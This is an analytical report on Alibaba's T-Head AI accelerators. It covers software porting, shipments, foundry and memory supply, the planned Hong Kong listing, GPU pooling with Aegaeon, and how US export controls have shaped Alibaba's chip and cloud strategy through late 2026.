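How much work it takes to move a model to T-Head's chips depends on the model's code. A model in plain PyTorch may need few changes if T-Head's libraries contain every routine it calls. But developers often write their own CUDA code for the slowest steps, and engineers must recompile or rewrite that code and tune it for a chip with different memory and links. They must also check that the results match, because small rounding differences can build up over weeks of training.

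T-Head has tried to shorten this work by staying close to Nvidia's conventions. eWeek's *New Alibaba AI Chip Could Replace Nvidia Hardware in China* cites an August 2025 Wall Street Journal report that developers could adapt Nvidia software to run on a new Alibaba chip. Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note* supports this, since the SDK's mathematical routines and monitoring tool, ppu-smi, have names that closely follow Nvidia's. The note also lists faults typical of a younger product, including an error in multiplying very large matrices and a slowdown on clusters of several 810E machines.

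On 18 July 2026, T-Head released its SAIL software as open source (Yicai Global, *From Single Cards to Full Systems*, 2026). Outside developers can now look for faults and add support for new models without waiting for T-Head.

Some very large models already run on Zhenwu chips. In April 2026, T-Head adapted Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 series, whose largest model has a trillion parameters, to the 810E. Jessie Wu reports that M890 supernodes support Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, which have more than 2 trillion. But a chip company will assign its own engineers to adapt a famous model. A manufacturer with ten years of its own CUDA code may find it much harder to switch to Zhenwu chips, and T-Head has published little about such cases.

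### How many chips, and for whom

On its March 2026 earnings call, Alibaba said T-Head had delivered 470,000 AI chips in total. By April the total was 560,000, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026). Both that article and 袁传玺's *阿里全资子公司平头哥拟赴港独立上市* (2026) give 560,000 as the total for the Zhenwu series. Peddie attributes all of these chips to the M890, but Alibaba unveiled the M890 only in May, so most of them were probably 810Es.

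The research firm IDC estimated that T-Head shipped 265,000 chips in 2025, or about 22,000 a month. That was just under 7 percent of a Chinese market of about 4 million accelerators. Alibaba's second total is 90,000 higher than its first, which implies a faster pace in early 2026, though the company has not given exact cut-off dates for either.

T-Head had more than 400 customers for its Zhenwu chips at the January launch, including State Grid, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the carmaker XPeng, and more than 650 by early August. Eddie Wu has said that over 60 percent of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud serve outside customers. These customers rent computing from Alibaba, so the figure does not measure chip sales to other companies. Some chips go into sites that Alibaba shares with others. A data center in Shaoguan, built with China Telecom, runs on 10,000 Zhenwu chips and is due to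 grow to 100,000, according to *Alibaba Unveils AI Chip in Bid to Counter Nvidia*.

Demand from outside customers is better evidence of the chips' quality than Alibaba's own use, because outside customers can choose another supplier. But Beijing bars foreign chips from state-funded data centers, and Nvidia's have been scarce in China, so many customers may have chosen Zhenwu over Huawei's chips, or over waiting, rather than over Nvidia's.

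Card counts are also a poor measure of computing power. If an 810E performs about 200 trillion operations per second, 560,000 of them can do as much arithmetic as about 113,000 H200s. Their combined memory equals that of about 380,000 H200s. Future totals will be just as hard to interpret, because a V900 will count as one card but may do as much arithmetic as nine 810Es.

### Who makes them

TSMC made the Hanguang 800 on a 12-nanometer process. Alibaba did not name the manufacturer of the 5-nanometer Yitian 710, but Fortune (2021) pointed out that only TSMC and Samsung could mass-produce such chips.

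T-Head was developing a 5-nanometer AI chip when the US introduced its first controls on AI chips in October 2022. A month later the Financial Times reported that T-Head was studying how to slow the chip to stay within the new limits, which could take months and cost more than $10 million. The startup Biren had cut the transfer rate of its chip from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second, just under the US threshold of 600, hoping TSMC would make it. T-Head replied that its core products were only for Alibaba's own use and complied with all regulations (TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022)).

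It is unclear what happened to that chip. The 810E does not appear to come from a redesign like Biren's, because its links run at 700 gigabytes per second, above the 2022 threshold. T-Head could have complied with the 2022 rule by limiting computing speed instead of link speed, since the rule applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds. It could also have moved production to a Chinese foundry.

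Most reports on the 810E suggest that a Chinese foundry makes it. TrendForce and *Alibaba's T-Head PPU* (Peddie) both describe a domestic 7-nanometer process. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a new Alibaba chip then in testing was made in China, while TSMC had made the company's earlier one (summarized in Goreja, 2025, *Alibaba develops new AI chip*). This conflicts with the other reports if the earlier chip was the 810E, but not if it was the Hanguang 800. TSMC could have made the 810E, which the roadmap dates to early 2024, because it told Alibaba and others only later that year that it would stop making their most advanced chips from 13 November (*Further Chip Restrictions on China*). T-Head has not named the foundry for any Zhenwu chip.

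SMIC most likely makes T-Head's current chips. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) lists T-Head among seven Chinese designers that rely on SMIC's N+2 process, roughly a 7-nanometer technology, for their high-end products. It estimates that only about 20 percent of the chips from SMIC's newer processes work. The V900's extra performance therefore has to come from a process that produces many defective chips, from more silicon per chip, or from better design. The US limits on foreign foundries could also affect T-Head's CPUs. The Yitian 710 has about 60 billion transistors, twice the 30 billion at which the January 2025 rule starts to block a Chinese designer's orders.

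TrendForce considers SMIC's capacity the main limit on Chinese accelerators, because SMIC struggles to import equipment and spare parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the American chip research firm SemiAnalysis, instead named memory as the bottleneck. It put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. T-Head's volumes so far fit SemiAnalysis' view. If each accelerator needs one die of close to the maximum size, a wafer holds 60 of them, and half work, T-Head's 265,000 chips in 2025 would have needed about 740 wafers a month, less than 2 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even if T-Head needed several times as many wafers, capacity would limit it mainly because Huawei and the other designers want the same wafers.

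### Where the memory comes from

T-Head has not named its HBM supplier either. Samsung is the most plausible source for the 810E. Chinese companies stockpiled about 11.4 million Samsung stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. At six stacks per chip, 560,000 accelerators would use about 3.4 million stacks, or 30 percent of the stockpile, which T-Head has to share with Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

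The source of the M890's memory is less clear. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, had announced neither mass production nor customer validation of HBM3 by July 2026 (虎嗅网's *3万亿长鑫，“第四把椅子”能坐多久？* (2026)). In late November, *阿里腾讯百度齐交底，国产AI芯片不藏了* (俊熹, 2026) described mass production of Chinese HBM as still to come, and supernodes and fast links as the way to manage until then. T-Head may be using HBM3 that it or a supplier bought before December 2024, or unannounced Chinese memory.

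A stockpile would help less with the V900. Six 36-gigabyte stacks would provide its 216 gigabytes of memory, but the Korean manufacturers began mass-producing stacks of that size only shortly before the controls. Nine 24-gigabyte stacks would give the same total, but fitting more stacks around the processor makes packaging harder. Either way, Alibaba's 2027 schedule depends on a memory supply it has not described, which is a better reason to doubt the schedule than anything in the V900's specifications.

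### The Hong Kong listing

A stock market listing could help resolve some of these questions. T-Head filed confidentially on 11 September 2026 to list in Hong Kong, and Alibaba announced the filing on 10 November. The exchange has agreed to the spin-off, but its listing committee must still approve the listing, and T-Head must complete a filing with China's securities regulator. Alibaba expects to keep control and has not decided the size of the offering (TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026)). DoNews reported a plan to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027.

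Alibaba's stated reasons are mostly financial. Investors could value T-Head separately, and T-Head could borrow and sell shares in its own name. Alibaba also hopes to raise T-Head's standing with customers and suppliers. T-Head certainly needs more money than its registered capital. *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that this capital rose from 300 million yuan to 1 billion in June 2026.

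The only public figure for T-Head's business so far is a rough one, annual revenue of more than 10 billion yuan. Divided by 265,000 chips, that would be about 38,000 yuan ($5,600) each, less than half the H20's reported price. But part of the revenue comes from other products, and Alibaba largely sets the price, since it buys from its own subsidiary.

A Hong Kong prospectus normally contains three years of accounts, the terms of dealings with the parent company, and the largest customers' and suppliers' shares of sales and purchases. T-Head's would show whether it makes money on its chips and how much it sells outside the group. Companies often call their suppliers "Supplier A" and "Supplier B", so the foundry might stay unnamed, but heavy dependence on one manufacturer would be visible. Inventories and advance payments would give a rough idea of how much memory T-Head has stockpiled. Because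 T-Head filed confidentially, none of this has to become public until the exchange has held its listing hearing.

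## How the controls changed Alibaba's decisions

In May 2023 Alibaba's board approved a plan to spin off the whole cloud business, distribute its shares to Alibaba's shareholders and list it within a year. On 16 November 2023, a month after Washington announced the rule that stopped sales of the A800 and H800, Alibaba dropped the plan. It said the wider chip restrictions had made the cloud business's prospects uncertain, and that a full spin-off might no longer raise its value for shareholders. The group's New York shares fell by about 9 percent that day.

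The decision not to spin off the cloud business is more directly linked to the controls than any other before 2026, because Alibaba itself named them as the reason. The explanation is plausible because a separate cloud company would have had to tell new investors how many accelerators it could buy, which nobody knew, and would have lost financial support from the shopping business.

But the cloud business had other problems. Its revenue grew only 2 percent in the September 2023 quarter, and Daniel Zhang, who was going to run the separate company, had quit unexpectedly that month. On the same day, Alibaba also postponed the listing of its grocery chain Freshippo, which does not depend on AI chips. The controls were probably one reason among several, and an easier one to give investors than slow growth.

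### Buying what Nvidia could still sell

Alibaba kept buying the Nvidia chips that were still legal. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had together ordered about $1 billion of A800s for that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule banned the A800 before the 2024 deliveries could begin.

In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Alibaba and Tencent had tested Nvidia's replacement chips for China and planned to buy far fewer than they had intended before the rule. Chinese cloud companies were also moving some orders to domestic suppliers and to their own chips, which is early evidence that the controls shifted demand towards T-Head. In April 2024 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said the controls had hurt Alibaba's ability to sell high-end computing to customers, but that Chinese companies had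 enough chips in stock to keep training models for another year or 18 months.

The reluctance did not last. DeepSeek's sudden popularity in January 2025 raised demand for inference across China, apparently enough to make Nvidia's weakened H20 chip attractive. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of that year.

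From mid-2025 Beijing also discouraged these purchases. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. In 2026 Beijing rationed the H200. US export controls alone therefore do not explain Alibaba's growing use of T-Head's chips since mid-2025.

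Still, Beijing's pressure may be partly a response to US policy. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said America wanted to sell China only its fourth-best chips and get Chinese developers addicted to them. The Financial Times later reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting. If Beijing expects to lose access to US chips, it also has a practical reason to make Chinese companies find other suppliers early.

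### Training in Southeast Asia

Alibaba could also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers rented from operators that were not Chinese-owned. According to its unnamed sources, this overseas training had increased steadily since the US government restricted the H20 in April.

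Training abroad is easier to tie to the controls than the chip purchases are. Chinese law restricts sending personal data out of the country, which makes training abroad awkward for a Chinese company, and Alibaba would have had much less reason to do it if it had enough good chips at home. But Alibaba has not disclosed how much of Qwen's training took place abroad. Not every foreign data center is a way around the controls, either, because a cloud company needs sites abroad to serve local customers. ServerNews' *Alibaba Cloud намерена всё больше полагаться на ИИ-чипы собственной разработки* (2026) lists new Alibaba sites in South Korea, Japan, France and Malaysia.

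The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that computing rented abroad could make up about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). The new rule on remote access came out the following month.

### Serving more models with fewer chips

A company short of chips can also try to waste fewer of them. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba did this in Model Studio, the marketplace where Alibaba Cloud's customers pay to use many models. Of 779 models, 94 percent received only 1.35 percent of the requests but tied up 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs, because each model had its own GPUs reserved for it.

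An obvious remedy is to pool the GPUs, so that several models take turns on each one. Earlier systems could switch models only after finishing a request, which took about 17 seconds on average. If 100 models each receive 0.037 requests a second, or about two a minute, the number busy at any moment is on average

100 × (1 − e^(−0.037 × 16.79)) ≈ 46.

Each busy model needs a GPU, so 100 models still need about 46 GPUs, and pooling puts only about two models on each.

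Aegaeon switches a GPU between models in the middle of an answer, between word fragments. It moves the unfinished answer's intermediate data into the server's ordinary memory, loads another model, works on that model's answer for a while, and switches back. Users may not notice the pause, because a GPU can produce text faster than the promised delivery speed, and the text already waiting covers the gap. Most of the engineering went into speeding up the switch. The team cut the delay by up to 97 percent, to under a second, by reusing software that would otherwise have to restart and by loading the next model in advance. In a test on 16 H800s, six GPUs processed users' prompts and the other ten generated the answers for up to 70 models.

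The trial in Model Studio covered 47 models, 28 with 1.8 to 7 billion parameters and 19 with 32 to 72 billion. They had previously run on 1,192 H20s. With Aegaeon they needed 213, 82 percent fewer, and the team observed no missed response-time targets during 70 hours of monitoring. Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced that it had deployed the core technology in Model Studio.

Alibaba had started, though, with more than eleven times as many GPUs as it needed to run one copy of each model. The 28 small models ran on one GPU each and the 19 large ones on four each, so a single copy of all 47 would take 28 + 19 × 4 = 104 GPUs. The rest were presumably for spare copies to cover busy periods and breakdowns. Much of the saving must therefore have come from letting the models share their spare capacity.

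The saving across the whole marketplace would also be far below 82 percent. If Aegaeon freed 82 percent of all the GPUs assigned to little-used models, that would be about 4,400 of the 30,000, or 15 percent. Sharing spare capacity among the popular models could free more.

Pooling does little for large training runs because they leave no idle gaps for another model to fill, and interrupting one chip would hold up the rest. Alibaba could move the freed chips to training, but if all 4,400 were H20s, they would provide only as much arithmetic as about 660 H800s, a third of the number DeepSeek used to train V3.

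Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* links the reduction to the tight supply of Nvidia chips in China. Xiang and colleagues say they aimed to lower operating costs, a goal any cloud company would share. Scarcity makes each saved GPU more valuable, but Alibaba might well have built Aegaeon without a shortage.

### The earnings call of November 2026

The US government announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, three days before Alibaba reported its quarterly results. Eddie Wu told analysts that the rule would affect the next year's products and services and that the supply chain was still uncertain (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Cloud revenue had just grown by 53 percent, but Wu expected growth to slow to 30 to 45 percent in 2027 and return to 50 percent or more by 2028. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to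 Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) applies the 30 to 45 percent forecast to the financial year starting in April 2027 and puts the recovery in the second half of 2028.

Wu also said that Alibaba might lower the 20-gigawatt data center target it had set two months earlier. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* attributes the possible cut to large changes in computing policy around the world. Capital expenditure might also fall somewhat, though Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing and its supply chain.

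Wu expects the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips to come from T-Head after 2027. Yicai Global reports that T-Head's best chips will go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to a few close partners. It also reports that Alibaba will buy a wider range of chips for inference, including some from other Chinese companies.

Alibaba's plans for its cloud business abroad are less definite. CEO Wu Yongming was still assessing how the export rules would affect that business and said that AI services abroad might need more foreign partners, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026). In the long run, Alibaba might export its own chips, but only after meeting demand in China.

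Alibaba kept its targets for 2030, which include $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers. This is weaker evidence of resilience than it sounds, because Alibaba could have a poor 2027 and still reach the revenue target. The cloud segment now earns about $36 billion a year. Growth of 30 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2028 would bring that to about $71 billion, and two more years at 19 percent would take it to $100 billion. The growth needed is somewhat higher because the target excludes sales within the group.

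Ganglani quotes Wu as saying on the call that T-Head's current chips "are already capable of fully supporting" the training of very large models. Yicai Global reports that Alibaba is using its own chips to train the next generation of Qwen and expects them to fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. Alibaba also plans to start producing and selling the V900 then, so the two accounts may refer to different chips. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) also reports that the next-generation Qwen training is under way, and that the V900's successor, the J900, should enter mass production in 2027.

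The claim is believable for models of a certain size. One of Alibaba's clusters of 10,000 810Es probably has nearly the same peak arithmetic speed as the H800s that trained DeepSeek V3. But V3 dates from 2024, and peak speed does not measure how well 10,000 chips work together for weeks. Alibaba has not said how many chips are training the new Qwen, or whether they are doing all of the training or only the later stages. Wu also had a reason to praise T-Head's chips, because the company had announced its planned listing nine days earlier. According to ServerNews, Alibaba had acknowledged in March that the chips still lagged behind Nvidia's and AMD's.

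### What Tencent said

Tencent, the owner of WeChat, held its earnings call the day before. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs inference and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Its president, Martin Lau, agreed that domestic suppliers should be able to provide enough chips for inference. But he said that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train, and that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

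This division fits what is known about the chips. Inference can run on modest chips, while Chinese companies had been renting clusters abroad for large training runs. Wu was more guarded than Lau about the effect on Qwen, saying it was too early to know.

Alibaba forecast slower cloud growth while Tencent saw no impact, even though Alibaba has its own chip designer. One likely reason is that Alibaba's cloud business was growing faster and therefore needed far more new chips. It was growing at 53 percent, while revenue in the Tencent segment that includes cloud rose by 9.4 percent.

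### Do the controls hold Alibaba back or speed up its chips?

Analysts at Mizuho Securities think the new rule will limit the computing available to Alibaba and slow its cloud growth in the financial year to March 2028. They call this a delay that doesn't weaken the case for investing, and they raised their price target for the shares, according to 凤凰网财经's *阿里三季度财报* (2026). James Chai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told Chan that Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips and that the rule cuts off a huge part of their computing.

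At the September quarter's rate, cloud revenue is 244 billion yuan a year. If it grew by 30 to 45 percent instead of 53 percent, the delay would cost Alibaba roughly 20 to 56 billion yuan in revenue in the first year. If revenue then grew by 50 percent in the second year, it would still be 5 to 15 percent lower than if it had grown by 53 percent and then 50. To catch up fully, Alibaba's cloud revenue would have to grow faster than Wu has forecast, or keep growing fast for longer.

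It is unclear how much of the slowdown comes from the rule. Reports of the call give no earlier growth target for 2027, and Yicai Global writes that the target "remains" 30 to 45 percent, which suggests it had not changed. Growth of 53 percent is also hard to sustain as a business gets larger. But Wu said that demand for computing still exceeded supply, and if Alibaba can sell all the computing it has, losing access to chips will directly reduce its revenue. Wu also cast doubt on a data center target set only two months earlier. Together, these statements are good evidence that the controls constrain Alibaba, at least until T-Head can produce many more chips.

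Lau also argues that the controls will speed up China's chip industry, because all Chinese companies will have to rely on domestic suppliers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a similar argument in May 2025, calling the export controls a failure that had spurred Chinese competitors on. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is real. Alibaba, T-Head's parent company, was already buying its chips and now has few alternatives. Because T-Head can count on those orders, it can commit to wafers and memory earlier. Alibaba's engineers also have to make Qwen work on T-Head's chips even when Nvidia's would be easier to use, and each fault they fix makes the next model easier to run.

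Both views can be right, since Wu expects the harm in 2027 and the benefit from 2028. Neither shows what Alibaba would have done without the controls. Alibaba was already designing AI chips when the US issued its first rule on them. In August 2026, three months before the latest rule, Wu planned to replace more purchased chips with T-Head's and expected this to raise margins, ServerNews reports. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, although neither faced export controls. Google has used its own since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them, and Amazon announced its first in 2018.

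Google and Amazon are a reasonable guide to what Alibaba would do without export controls. It would probably still design accelerators and use them widely for its own models. But Google and Amazon also buy large numbers of Nvidia chips because many cloud customers want them, while Alibaba plans to get nearly all its new chips from T-Head. This much heavier reliance on its own chips is the part of Alibaba's strategy most likely to result from the controls and Beijing's response to them.

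Without the controls, T-Head's chips might also have been better, because it could have ordered from TSMC and bought current memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, as American designers do. US policy has given T-Head a more committed customer but made its chips harder to manufacture, and that commitment does not give T-Head access to the memory it lacks.
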